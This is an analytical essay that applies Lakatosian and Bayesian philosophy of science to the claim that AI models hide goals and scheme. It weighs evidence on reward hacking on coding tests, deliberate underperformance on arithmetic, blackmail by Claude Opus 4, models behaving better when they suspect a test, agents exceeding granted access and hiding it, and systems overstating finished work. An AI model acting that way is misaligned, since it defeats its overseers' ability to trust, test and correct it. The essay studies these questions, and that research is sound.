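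Worrall adds that passing is a matter of degree, and he illustrates this with the motion of Mars. Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes moves backward for a while. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, explained this by having Mars travel on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one, and he chose the size and speed of the small circle to fit the observations. His theory then correctly implied that Mars would look brightest while moving backward. Copernicus needed no such adjustment, because if the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun at different rates, the Earth must sometimes overtake Mars, which then appears to move backward and is at its closest and brightest. So Copernicus's theory gets credit for predicting both the backward motion and the brightness, and Ptolemy's only for the brightness.

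The rival thesis, that models are helpful because developers reward helpfulness, explains most of the good behaviour without special adjustments, as Copernicus's theory explained the motion of Mars. The missing-opportunity reading does too, because a schemer who cannot yet win has an obvious reason to behave well. The missing-skill reading is more like Ptolemy's theory, because its defenders must set the level of ability that deception requires above that of today's models. If they choose that level by looking at which models have behaved well, the good behaviour is not evidence for their reading, and they need other evidence to support it.

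### What counts as new

Lakatos first defined a new fact as one nobody expected. On that definition, Einstein would get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, since astronomers had known about the problem for decades. In *On Novel Facts*, Carrier traces the attempts of Lakatos's followers to improve the definition. Elie Zahar suggested that a fact is new for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Alan Musgrave objected that this makes the strength of the evidence depend on the theorist's biography. If two people reached the same theory by different routes, the same fact could support it for one and not for the other.

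Carrier shows that the biographical research can be hopeless. Historians disagree about which puzzle led Antoine Lavoisier to his oxygen theory of burning. They have suggested the way diamonds vanish when strongly heated, the weight that metals gain when heated in air, the fizzing of substances that give off gas, and several others. On Zahar's definition, we would have to settle that dispute before we knew which experiments supported the theory.

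On Carrier's own proposal, a hypothesis explains a fact without being ad hoc if it also explains at least one other, independent fact that either conflicts with the rival theory or can't be explained by it. This test doesn't depend on what the theorist had in mind, so we can apply it to AI without asking what Bostrom or Carlsmith were thinking. For each piece of misconduct, we ask whether it is independent of the good behaviour, and whether it conflicts with or can't be explained by the rival thesis that models do what training rewards.

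### What the core thesis now predicts

Each reading of "cannot yet deceive profitably" adds something different to the core thesis, so each amended thesis makes different predictions.

| Reading | New prediction | Does the rival thesis predict it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Clumsy attempts to deceive, then skilled ones, as models improve | Only if training rewarded them |
| Missing goal | Models trained on longer tasks begin to sacrifice present success for ends nobody gave them | Only if training rewarded those ends |
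| Missing opportunity | Worse conduct when a model believes that nobody is watching | Often |

If the missing-skill reading is right, models already have unintended goals and are still developing the ability to pursue them by deception. Abilities rarely develop all at once. A toddler learning to hide, for example, may stand behind a curtain with his feet showing. A model should likewise be able to form a deceptive plan some time before it can conceal one, and during that period people should see failed attempts at deception.

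Some invented figures show what to look for. Suppose we give each of three successive models 100 chances to deceive.

| Model | Attempts | Share that people detect | Attempts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Middle | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Late | 60 | 5% | 3 |

The number of deceptions rises throughout, but the number that people detect rises and then falls. A defender who holds this reading must therefore predict a period of increasing, visible and rather incompetent misconduct. If that period never comes, her prediction has failed. She can't use the last row to excuse its absence, because models would have to pass through the middle row to get there.

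Her only possible reply is that models will understand how bad they are at deceiving before they try it, and will wait. That is possible, but it is the missing-opportunity reading.

The missing-goal reading predicts that, if long tasks produce long-range goals, a model trained on tasks lasting weeks should give up points on its current task for a later gain more often than an otherwise similar model trained on shorter tasks. Researchers could test this by comparing such models directly. The rival thesis also allows long-range goals, since rewarding a model for a company's profits over a year may well produce a model that has those profits as its goal. But a model that pursued an end its training never rewarded, across unrelated jobs, would count against the rival thesis.

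It is harder to make predictions from the missing-opportunity reading. As the earlier comparison of gains and losses showed, it implies that small deceptions will come before large ones only if a model expects to lose little from being discovered. The reading does imply that a schemer will behave better when it thinks people are watching, but a schemer that thinks people might always be watching will always behave well.

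The missing-opportunity reading explains the good behaviour of today's models more naturally than the other two, without any adjustment, but it predicts the least about what we should see next. It fits either outcome, because a defender can say that a model that misbehaves has found its opportunity and that a model that behaves well is still waiting for one. A defender can solve this problem only by naming an act that would be worth the risk to a model with hidden goals, and a situation in which the model would believe it was safe.

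### Conduct when watched

In experiments on the models o3 and o4-mini, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that believing they were being tested made the models take fewer covert actions. This bears on the prediction about how models behave when watched. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar change in behavior in 2019, so the core thesis deserves some credit for leading people to look for it.

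It is less clear whether the explanation deserves more credit than its rival. Training can only reward conduct that the grader notices. If it punishes rule-breaking that the grader catches but rewards good results when the grader misses the violation, it rewards following the rules only under inspection. A pupil can learn in the same way to copy his homework only in subjects where the teacher never checks, without having any plan for later life.

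Both explanations can account for the sharp fall in covert actions after the training, although it seems at first to favour the rival. If models do what training rewards, we should expect a large and immediate response to training. A defender can cite Cotra's warning that punishing early misconduct may teach models patience, which would also lead to fewer covert actions.

The two accounts predict different results if we divide the trials by whether the model suspected a test. If training changed what the models are disposed to do, covert actions should have fallen about as much in trials where the model didn't suspect a test as in trials where it did. If training only taught the models to be careful, most of the fall should be in trials where they were suspicious. The researchers' finding about belief suggests that some of the fall came from caution, but it doesn't show how much.

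### Cheating and reward hacking

Yudkowsky and Soares count Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks as evidence for their view. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. Training did produce something unwanted here, and the cheating is minor, takes little effort and is easy to catch, as the first deceptions should be if the explanation is right.

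The rival thesis predicts the cheating at least as well, since training that rewards passing the tests also rewards cheating on them. By Carrier's standard, the cheating does not support the core thesis, because it neither contradicts the rival thesis nor falls outside what the rival can predict. Scheming also differs from ordinary dishonesty in serving a later goal, and there is no sign of one here, since the model gets its reward at once.

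This applies to much of the evidence that people cite on either side. A model that lies to finish a job shows that training can produce models that lie, but the lie supports the core thesis in particular only if it serves some goal beyond the score. One way to check would be to remove the connection between the cheating and the reward and see whether the cheating stops. A reward hacker should stop, while a model with a further goal should continue whenever cheating still serves that goal.

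In 2024, Apollo Research found that some models did worse on arithmetic when they had a reason not to do well. A disposition to earn the highest available score does not by itself explain this, because the models gave up success on the task in front of them over what they expected to follow from it. But the experimenters had given them that reason. The result is therefore strong evidence that such models had the skill to do this, but weak evidence, if any, that they had goals of their own that would have led them to do it unprompted.

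### Misconduct that looks human

Blackmail is harder for the rival thesis to explain than cheating. Nobody supposes that Anthropic rewarded Claude Opus 4 for blackmailing people, so "training yields roughly the dispositions it rewards" does not obviously predict it. Barnett and colleagues say that such misconduct is all too human. They could add that a language model first learns to continue an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail, so a model in a situation that resembles the plot of a thriller may do what characters in thrillers do.

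That is an auxiliary hypothesis, which defenders of the rival thesis added to explain an awkward observation. It has to meet the same standard as the capability explanation, and it does make new predictions. The misconduct should become rarer when researchers keep the facts of the situation but describe them in a way that resembles no familiar story. It should follow the habits of human wrongdoers even where those habits are useless to a machine. And if developers train a model on different writing, its misconduct should change too.

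The core thesis predicts a different pattern. If a hidden goal lies behind the blackmail, telling the story differently should matter little as long as blackmail would advance that goal just as much. The model's misconduct should also be consistent across settings, since it would serve the same goal in each. An observer who saw ten such incidents should be able to make a reasonable guess at the goal and use it to predict the eleventh.

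Humanlike misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence against the core thesis than Barnett and colleagues suggest. People lie, flatter and blackmail because these are effective ways to get what they want from others, and a machine with quite alien goals might use them for the same reason. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode supports their side better in one respect, because it is hard to think of any hidden goal that it advanced. S.K.'s objection that hardly any person would behave this way shows at most that the imitation was bad.

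### Counting misconduct as models improve

The total number of incidents is a poor test of the prediction that misconduct will rise with capability. People give stronger models more work, longer tasks and wider access to other systems, so incidents may grow even if each model is better behaved than the last. If one model causes 10 incidents in a million tasks and its successor causes 40 in eight million, the total has quadrupled but the rate has halved. A low rate can also mislead if most of the tasks were trivial, because the model had few chances to do anything seriously wrong.

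Developers also train each new model against the misconduct they found in the previous one, so a falling rate of misconduct may only reflect that training. Comparing successive models before this part of their training, in the same situations and with the same amount of temptation, would be more informative. If strategic misconduct rose from one model to the next, the core thesis would have passed a fair test. If it stayed flat while the models kept getting better at planning and at recognising tests, there would be good reason to doubt the missing-skill reading.

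All the cases of misconduct above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they can't settle a₂₀₂₆, the claim that the models of late 2026 are capable enough for the core thesis to show in their behaviour. The same comparison applies to newer incidents. Suppose an agent on a long task goes beyond the access its developers gave it and covers its tracks. This shows skill, and it is the sort of botched attempt that the missing-skill reading predicts. If breaking in was also the quickest way to finish the task, the rival thesis predicts it too. The incident would favour the core thesis if the agent went on after the task no longer required it, or tried to secure something useful to it in later, unrelated work.

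On the evidence from these older models, neither side has made the kind of prediction that Halley made. The core thesis led people to look for behavior that depends on whether a model is being watched, and they found some. The rival thesis explains most of the same behavior and gives a simpler account of the cheating, but it doesn't fully explain the blackmail on its own. By Lakatos's standard, neither side can claim to have replaced the other.

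### A threshold that keeps moving

Suppose that in 2023 Tom says models will start to deceive strategically once they can tell tests from real use. By 2025 the best models can do this well, though not as well as people, and Ruth's assistant is still polite. Tom then says models need to be as good as people at telling the two apart. When they are, he says they need to be able to keep up a deception for a month, and when they can do that, he says they need to be able to run without human help. Each of these claims is testable and reasonable on its own, and each would pass Popper's rule about single hypotheses.

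Lakatos would look at Tom's four predictions about when deception would begin as a series. Three have failed, and each time Tom only raised the threshold, without predicting anything else. This is the clearest sign that the programme is degenerating. The failures are less damaging than his learning nothing from them. Raising the threshold would have been progress if he had explained why recognising tests was not enough, and if that explanation had led him to an unexpected fact about how models behave.

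Ruth's programme is degenerating just as fast if she explains each new piece of misconduct only after the event.

Lakatos refused to say how many such failures are too many. He thought a programme that had fallen far behind could always recover. His example was the theory that heat is the motion of tiny particles, which lagged behind its rival for decades until 1905, when it explained the jittering of specks in a liquid. Critics may feel that this lets Tom hold out forever. Lakatos answered that people may back a losing programme, but both sides must keep a public record of their successes and failures.

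Lakatos's account of the neutrino shows what Tom would need. Some radioactive atoms give off electrons, and in the early twentieth century these electrons seemed to carry away less energy than the atoms had lost. Physicists could either give up conservation of energy, as some proposed, or suppose that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Enrico Fermi built a theory around the unseen particle in 1933 and 1934, but it clashed with measurements on radium E, the substance most laboratories were using. Lakatos thought that even in 1936 nobody could have seen any serious sign of progress in Fermi's programme.

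Radium E turned out to be a very unusual case. Fermi's defenders could have said so from the beginning, just as Tom says today's models are a special case, and they would have been right. But the theory's predictions about other radioactive atoms eventually vindicated it, once physicists learned to make those atoms in quantity. It predicted with great accuracy how quickly they decay and how the energies of their electrons are distributed.

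## Calculating how much the explanation costs the core thesis

Lakatos refused to say how many failures a theory can survive. Bayesians, who treat degrees of confidence as probabilities, try to work out how much each failure should lower confidence in the theory. Defenders who save a theory by giving up an assumption that was probably true should end up much less confident in the theory, but only slightly less confident if the assumption was doubtful from the start. The probabilities below are illustrations unless a named writer supplied them.

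### Bayes' rule

P(h) is how confident someone is in h before seeing the evidence e, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(h|e), read as "the probability of h given e", is how confident she should be afterwards. Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) ÷ P(e)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds on h are P(h) ÷ P(not-h), so a probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1. In this form the rule becomes

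odds on h after e = odds on h before e × P(e|h) ÷ P(e|not-h)

Suppose the owner of the small firm thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that his bookkeeper plans to steal. He thinks an honest bookkeeper has a 90% chance of keeping accurate books for a year, and a thief, who might get impatient, has a 60% chance. After a year of accurate books, the odds fall by a third, to 2 to 27, and the probability falls to about 7%. The accurate books are weak evidence of her honesty, because most thieves would have kept them accurate too.

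### Newton and the moon

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used this rule to decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. His example was a slight, long-term speeding-up of the moon. The French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace thought he had derived it from Newton's theory, and other scientists saw this as a great triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and once he had corrected it, the theory no longer agreed with the observations. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed an assumption that they had previously found plausible, that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, our days get longer and the moon seems to speed up.)

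Dorling guessed that a typical scientist of the time was 90% confident in Newton's theory and 60% confident in the assumption. If the assumption was false, some poorly understood influence was disturbing the results, and Newton's theory and its rivals had the same chance of fitting them. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory could not explain the speeding-up, but hardly any rival could either. Dorling allowed that 2% of them might. Leaving out a factor that appears in every term and cancels, we get

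P(e|Newton) = 0.4

P(e|not Newton) = 0.4 + (0.02 × 0.6) = 0.412

The odds on Newton's theory fall from 9 to about 8.74, so its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.897. The probability of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Newton's theory survived mainly because the moon's motion was just as much of a problem for its rivals. Dorling showed that the theory's higher starting probability played only a minor role. If we instead start with the theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067.

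The core thesis has no such protection, because the rival thesis, that training yields roughly the dispositions it rewards, predicts that models will mostly behave well. Dorling's example of this weaker position was Marx, who expected workers' living standards to fall when most rival theories predicted they would rise. If every rival to Newton's theory had predicted the moon's acceleration, P(e|not Newton) would have been 1, and Dorling's original figures would have lowered the theory's probability from 0.90 to 0.78. When every rival predicts the evidence, we multiply the odds on the theory by the probability that the assumption was false.

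The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave a similar analysis in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They considered William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, which seemed to conflict with a measured value of about 35.8 for chlorine. On their figures, the probability of Prout's hypothesis falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the probability that the chemists' samples and measurements were reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.07. But the measurement was nearly right. Scientists discovered in the twentieth century that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A calculation can therefore follow Bayes' rule correctly and still lower the probability of the wrong assumption, if nobody has thought of the one that is actually false.

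### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), wanted to isolate the damage that a failed prediction does to a theory. Suppose h and a together rule out e, and then e happens. Whatever else we learn from this, we learn that h and a are not both true. Strevens asked how probable h is given that fact alone. He called the answer a partial posterior, and we can write it as Q(h). By the definition of conditional probability,

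Q(h) = P(h, and h and a are not both true) ÷ P(h and a are not both true)

If h is true and they are not both true, a must be false. The top line is therefore the probability of h without a, which is P(h)(1 − P(a|h)). The bottom line is 1 minus the probability that both are true, or 1 − P(a|h)P(h). So

Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

We can picture 100 tickets, each standing for an equally likely way the world might be. If P(h) is 0.5 and P(a|h) is 0.1, then h is true on 50 tickets, and a is also true on 5 of those 50. The failed prediction rules out these 5. Of the 95 that remain, h is true on 45, so Q(h) is 45/95, or about 0.47.

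We tear up none of the 50 tickets on which h is false. The odds on h therefore go from 50:50 to 45:50, which is a fall of one tenth. In general,

odds on h afterwards = odds on h before × (1 − P(a|h))

This is the same multiplication as in Dorling's case where every rival predicts the result. The multiplier does not include P(h), so people who start with very different opinions of a theory can agree on the factor by which a particular rescue lowers its probability.

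### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens distinguished glorious rescues of a theory from desperate ones. In a glorious rescue, the theory was well supported and the assumption its defenders gave up was comparatively weak. The contrary evidence therefore counts mostly against the assumption, and the theory combined with its new auxiliary assumption becomes much more believable. In a desperate rescue, the theory was weaker than the assumption, so the evidence counts mostly against the theory.

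An astronomer in 1846 might have been 95% confident in Newton's theory, but only 50% confident that there was no unseen planet large enough to disturb Uranus. After Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomer's confidence in the theory should fall to about 90%, while confidence in the combination of Newton's theory and an unseen planet should rise from 47.5% to about 90%. By contrast, someone might give astrology a 5% chance of being true and be 90% sure that her birth certificate gives the right time. After a horoscope fails completely, she should give astrology about a 0.5% chance. The combination of true astrology and a wrong birth certificate already had about that probability, so the failure hardly makes it more believable.

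Birth certificates are sometimes wrong, so the astrologer's excuse is not absurd. But it is a desperate rescue because she had little reason to believe in astrology in the first place and good reason to trust the certificate.

### Weak models and capable ones

Suppose Tom gives the core thesis a probability of 0.50 and Ruth gives it 0.10. The claim a is that a model is capable enough for the thesis to show in its behavior. Tom and Ruth might agree that, if the thesis is true, a has only a 10% chance of being true for an early chatbot that plans badly and knows little about its situation, and a 90% chance for a much more capable model. If the model behaves well, Strevens's formula gives these results.

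| Model | Chance of a if h is true | Tom, starting at 0.50 | Ruth, starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Capable | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Ruth and Tom should both treat the early chatbot's good behaviour as slight evidence against the core thesis. Ruth can't claim that it nearly refuted Tom's view, since she agrees that the thesis gave little reason to expect anything else. They can agree that the explanation makes the thesis only slightly less probable and still disagree about the thesis almost as much as before.

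Tom's confidence in the core thesis falls much further if capable models also behave well. The early models' good behavior has already lowered it from 0.50 to 0.47, and the same behavior from capable models would lower it to about 0.08. The capability explanation was a good one for the early models, but that doesn't make the second drop any smaller.

Rescues that each lower Tom's confidence in the thesis only slightly can together lower it a lot. If he needs ten separate rescues, each with a P(a|h) of 0.1, his confidence should fall from 0.50 to 0.26, and after twenty it should be 0.11. This calculation treats the rescues as independent, which they rarely are. If models lack the same ability two years running, their good behaviour in the second year lowers his confidence much less than it did in the first.

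Ruth might now say that the models of late 2026 are obviously capable, so P(a₂₀₂₆|h) must be at least 0.9. But a requires a goal and an opportunity as well as a skill. Suppose Tom thinks that, if the core thesis is true, there is a 95% chance that these models have the skill to deceive, a 60% chance that a model with the skill also has a goal worth deceiving for, and a 50% chance that a model with both has an opportunity worth taking. The product is about 0.29, which lowers his probability for h only from 0.47 to 0.39. More evidence of skill won't lower it to 0.08, because Tom has almost conceded that point already. Ruth should ask him what he bases the 60% and the 50% on.

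### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Q(h) equals the probability we should finally give h only if two conditions hold. First, e must be impossible when h and a are both true. Second, e must be as likely when h is true and a is false as it is when h and a are not both true. They are not both true in just two cases, when h is true without a and when h is false, so the second condition means that incapable models with bad goals behave as well as models without such goals.

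If either condition fails, we have to work out P(e|h) in full:

P(e|h) = P(a|h) × P(e|h and a) + (1 − P(a|h)) × P(e|h and not-a)

Suppose P(e|not-h) is 0.9, since even well-intentioned models might behave badly enough to spoil the record. For the early chatbot, P(a|h) is 0.1. If incapable schemers would also have a 0.9 chance of producing a good record, P(e|h) is 0.81, and Tom's probability for h falls from 0.50 to 0.47, as before. But we might expect models with bad goals and little skill to blunder. If they would produce a good record only half the time, P(e|h) is 0.45. That is half of P(e|not-h), so Tom's odds on h halve and his probability falls to 0.33.

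The less able models are to hide their goals, the more surprising it is that people saw so few signs of those goals. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that models behave well only because they cannot yet deceive, and that this explanation does little damage to the core thesis.

On the missing-opportunity reading, schemers behave just as well as aligned models until they can win. P(e|h) is then 0.9, the same as P(e|not-h), so Tom stays at 0.50 and Ruth at 0.10 however long the good behaviour lasts. A defender who takes this view can say that good behaviour is no evidence against the core thesis, but she must also admit that it is no evidence for it.

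Good behaviour would support the core thesis only if schemers behaved better than honest models. Dorling describes a case of this kind, in which someone at a well-run laboratory for extrasensory perception guesses a thousand cards in a row correctly. Believers say the ability is delicate, so they should not expect a perfect score, whereas a cheat could easily produce one. Dorling thinks the result would count heavily against extrasensory perception. A model that never made even an innocent mistake might raise a similar suspicion, but today's models make many such mistakes.

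The other condition can fail too. Capable models with bad goals might still produce a good record because their developers had trained away the visible signs or nobody noticed them. If there is a 20% chance of this, the good behaviour of capable models lowers Tom's confidence from 0.47 to 0.21 instead of 0.08. That is still a large fall, but his view remains worth discussing.

People also disagree about what the record shows. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. If that describes e correctly, then to judge its effect on the core thesis we have to ask whether this particular mixture of useful work and misleading reports was more likely under the core thesis or under its rivals, not just whether e is mostly benign.

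A failed prediction can even raise a theory's probability if the details of the result fit the theory better than they fit its rivals. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. They found the effect they expected, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2, and nobody could explain why. Dorling points out that without such currents there was almost no reason to expect an effect of that kind, so physicists rightly took the result as strong support. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

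Suppose, similarly, that a detailed record of good and bad behaviour had a 30% chance of occurring if the core thesis was true and the models were not yet capable, but only a 10% chance if the thesis was false. With P(a|h) at 0.1, Tom's confidence in the thesis should rise from 0.50 to 0.73, even though the plots he once expected never appeared. Whether any real record fits these numbers depends on the evidence about cheating, blackmail and behaviour under observation, much of which the rival thesis explains fairly well.

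### Fitelson and Waterman's objection

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified Duhem's problem by treating the evidence as if it showed only that h and a are not both true. They thought this simplification was much stronger than it looks, because real evidence usually shows more than that. A theory with a replacement auxiliary rarely gives the evidence exactly the same probability as the theory's rivals do.

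Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his aim. He meant Q(h) to capture only the part of the evidence's effect on the theory that comes from the clash between theory and auxiliary. We can add any other effects afterwards.

The case of the blundering schemers shows how the two parts fit together. If e is impossible when h and a are both true, we can write the full multiplier on the odds as

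(1 − P(a|h)) × P(e|h and not-a) ÷ P(e|not-h)

With the figures above, this is 0.9 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9), or 0.5. The clash accounts for the 0.9 and the missing blunders for the remaining factor of about 0.56. Strevens is right that these are different effects and that it is useful to know the size of each. But in this example the missing blunders, which he set aside, have a much larger effect than the clash, so anyone who used Q(h) alone to decide how far to believe the core thesis would be badly misled. Fitelson and Waterman's warning therefore matters more for AI than for a case in which the theory's rivals and its replacement auxiliary fit the evidence equally well.

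### Whose probabilities?

A more basic complaint is that the probabilities are only somebody's opinions. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem, in which the philosopher already knows which assumption scientists blamed and looks for numbers that justify their choice. If we swap the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the same method implies that the theory is at fault. Answering Duhem's question of which assumption to blame therefore depends on knowing which numbers are correct.

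In the case of the moon, swapping only the starting probabilities doesn't shift most of the blame to the theory. As Dorling showed, the assumption still loses the most probability, because the theory's rivals can't explain the moon's motion either. But when the rivals do predict the result, as with well-behaved models, swapping the starting probabilities reverses the outcome. If the theory starts at 0.9 and the assumption at 0.6, they end at 0.78 and 0.13, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Mayo's criticism therefore damages calculations about AI more than it damages the example she was criticizing.

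Mayo also distinguishes between having good grounds to blame an auxiliary and merely lacking good grounds to clear it. Dorling's figure of 0.003 amounts to near certainty that something was disturbing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Mayo thinks the moon's motion alone justified at most the weaker conclusion that nobody had yet ruled out such a disturbance. To say more, scientists would have had to find evidence about tidal friction.

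Suppose Tom is 99% confident in the core thesis. He is also 90% confident, whether or not the thesis is true, that the latest models are capable enough to reveal it. He then learns that the models behave well. Under Strevens's two conditions, his confidence in the thesis falls only to 91%, while his confidence that the models are capable enough falls to 8%. His arithmetic is correct, but he has concluded that the models are very unlikely to be capable enough without testing what they can do, and most of us would want him to test them first.

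If Tom does look, his answer may change. A test result that is ten times as likely if the models are capable as if they are not should lower his confidence in the core thesis from 91% to about 52%, and a second, independent result of the same strength should lower it to about 10%. Doubting that the models are capable protects the thesis only until there is strong evidence that they are.

Mayo also objects that we already know e. To estimate P(e|h), we have to imagine how strongly we would have expected the models to behave well if we hadn't seen them do it. This is hard to do honestly, so Tom should add his P(a|h) for the next model to the dated note he already owes Ruth.

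Laudan (1997) agreed with Mayo and called the Bayesian treatment "no solution at all". He had long argued that scientists appraising a theory should not be concerned mainly with its truth or probability. That may be a reasonable view of how to choose a research topic, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to release a powerful model, since the danger depends a great deal on how probable the core thesis is.

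The calculations show which disagreements matter, though they don't settle what Tom and Ruth should believe about AI. Tom and Ruth can leave P(h) aside and argue about whether the models were capable, how often incapable schemers would blunder, and how much misconduct people would have noticed. Each of these questions is easier to investigate than the core thesis as a whole.

### When it is rational to protect a belief

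Explaining away evidence against a favourite theory can be rational. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that a perfectly rational person will protect a belief under two conditions. She must have started out more confident in it than in the auxiliary hypothesis she gives up, and she must have other auxiliaries that make the surprising observation very likely. Her confidence in the belief still falls a little each time, but she puts most of the blame on the discarded auxiliary.

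Gershman calls the second condition the consistency assumption. In its strict form, P(e|h and not-a) is 1, so every alternative auxiliary that the believer takes seriously predicts exactly what happened. He thinks people often reason this way because they expect few causes to be at work and those causes to produce their effects reliably. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time. They inferred that something else was blocking it, rather than that it was unreliable.

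Defenders of the core thesis have three alternative auxiliaries, and these do not all predict good behaviour equally well. Suppose that, before seeing the record, Tom gives half his confidence in not-a to missing skill, a quarter to missing goal and a quarter to missing opportunity. He thinks a model that lacked only the skill would have a 10% chance of producing a good record, because it would usually give itself away. On the other two readings the chance is 90%. Then

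P(e|h and not-a) = (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.5

This figure took Tom from 0.50 to 0.33. The good behaviour should also change his mind about why models behave well. Missing skill's share of his confidence in not-a falls from half to a tenth, and the other two readings rise to 45% each. Moving between readings is legitimate here because the same calculation also lowers his confidence in the core thesis, which didn't happen when he switched readings earlier.

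If Tom used the consistency assumption instead, he would ignore the chance that clumsy schemers give themselves away, and he would underestimate how much the rescue lowers the probability of the core thesis. Gershman says the formula fails when evidence affects a theory other than by ruling out the conjunction, though he thinks this is probably rare. The missing-skill reading looks like one of the exceptions.

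Gershman uses the Bayesian analysis to describe how people think. He says he is not trying to show that it is the right standard for science, and he remarks that the same reasoning can lead people to preposterous beliefs. A strong starting belief protects a theory equally well whether the belief came from good evidence or from years of conversation with people who already agreed. So if Tom says his confidence in the core thesis entitles him to doubt that today's models are capable, Ruth should ask where that confidence came from.

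On this analysis, calling an auxiliary hypothesis "ad hoc" means only that it was improbable beforehand and fits the observation very well. There is no further fact about whether it is properly scientific. The explanation that models cannot yet deceive was therefore hardly ad hoc for the early chatbots, because most people would have thought it probable before seeing the chatbots' behavior. It becomes more ad hoc with each model that people would have expected to be able to deceive.

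### A published change of mind

People do sometimes lower their estimates for roughly this reason. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a LessWrong post that had appeared by late November 2025, is one example. It discusses models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models have learned a lot about how developers train AI, can reason about how to achieve goals, and have room in their written reasoning to think about taking over. The author says that in 2022 they might have put a non-negligible probability on such models scheming. Yet the models' reasoning in ordinary training showed no trace of scheming.

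The author's probability that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold would scheme fell from about 25% (a guess at what it would have been in 2022) to about 15%. If the whole drop came from the clash that Strevens describes, P(a|h) would be about 0.47, meaning that the author thought there was a nearly even chance that models like R1 were capable enough to reveal scheming.

That figure gives only a sense of how large the change was. The author was estimating the chance that certain future AIs will scheme, which is narrower than the core thesis, and the 15% allows for precautions that developers might take. Some of the change came from new arguments about why such models don't scheme. For example, they learn to reason mainly from human writing, which the author thinks makes benign reasoning more likely. The rewards they exploit in training also mostly don't favour schemers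 over other models. These arguments lower the probability of scheming directly, whether or not R1 was capable of it.

A commenter objected that one of OpenAI's experimental models reasoned openly and at great length about what its training would reward. They thought R1 did not scheme because it had no hidden goals and did not work over long enough periods for scheming to become a problem. If this missing-goal reading is right, R1's clean record should have weakened the core thesis less.

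## Checking whether the theory gives a reason for the explanation

Tom can protect the core thesis by giving a low probability to the claim that today's models are capable enough to reveal it, but Ruth will want to know where he got the number. By Samuel Schindler's coherence criterion, whether the explanation is ad hoc depends on Tom's answer.

### Schindler's definition

Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis H to save a theory T from contrary data E. On Schindler's definition, H is ad hoc if and only if E is evidence for H and neither T nor the accepted background theories give good reason to believe H rather than its denial. People choose such hypotheses to fit the data, and nearly all of them do, so whether H is ad hoc usually depends on whether T or the background theories give good reason to believe it.

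Here T is the core thesis, E is the mostly benign behaviour of today's models, and H is the claim that these models lack the skill, goal or opportunity they would need to gain from deception. If H includes a particular value, T or the background theories must give a reason for that value. For example, someone who says that deception begins at a certain level of ability needs a reason to think such a threshold exists and a reason to place it at that level.

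T gives a reason for H if it implies H, explains what would cause it, shows that it is an instance of a known regularity, or rules out the alternatives. Being consistent with H is not enough. The theory that whales are mammals is consistent with rain on Thursday but gives no reason to expect it. The more reasons T gives for H, and the stronger they are, the less ad hoc H is.

Schindler adds that the reasons must be theoretical, so further observations in H's favour are not enough by themselves, and that the theory supplying them must have empirical support. Without that support, anyone could justify any hypothesis by inventing a theory that implied it.

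The demand for theoretical reasons can look too strict. If engineers find that a bridge can carry only ten tonnes, that limit can explain why a lorry fell through it, even if we know nothing about steel. Similarly, a test showing that a chatbot cannot keep a lie consistent seems a good reason to say that it lacks the skill to deceive. Duerr and Wolf, in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, apply the criterion less strictly. They discuss why galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can explain. Most physicists suppose that there is unseen dark matter, while supporters of the theory MOND change the law of gravity instead. Duerr and Wolf judge MOND more ad hoc, partly because it fits poorly with established facts as well as with established theories. By that standard, the results of capability tests can also count as reasons for an explanation.

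### Why Venus stays near the Sun

Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun, so we see it only in the hours after sunset or before sunrise. In Ptolemy's system Venus, like Mars, moved on a small circle whose centre travelled around the Earth. This arrangement alone would let Venus appear anywhere along its path through the sky, even opposite the Sun. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore added a rule that the centre of the small circle always stays on the line between the Earth and the Sun. The rule fitted what they saw, but Schindler considers it ad hoc because nothing else in their system, or in the physics of the time, gave a reason to believe it.

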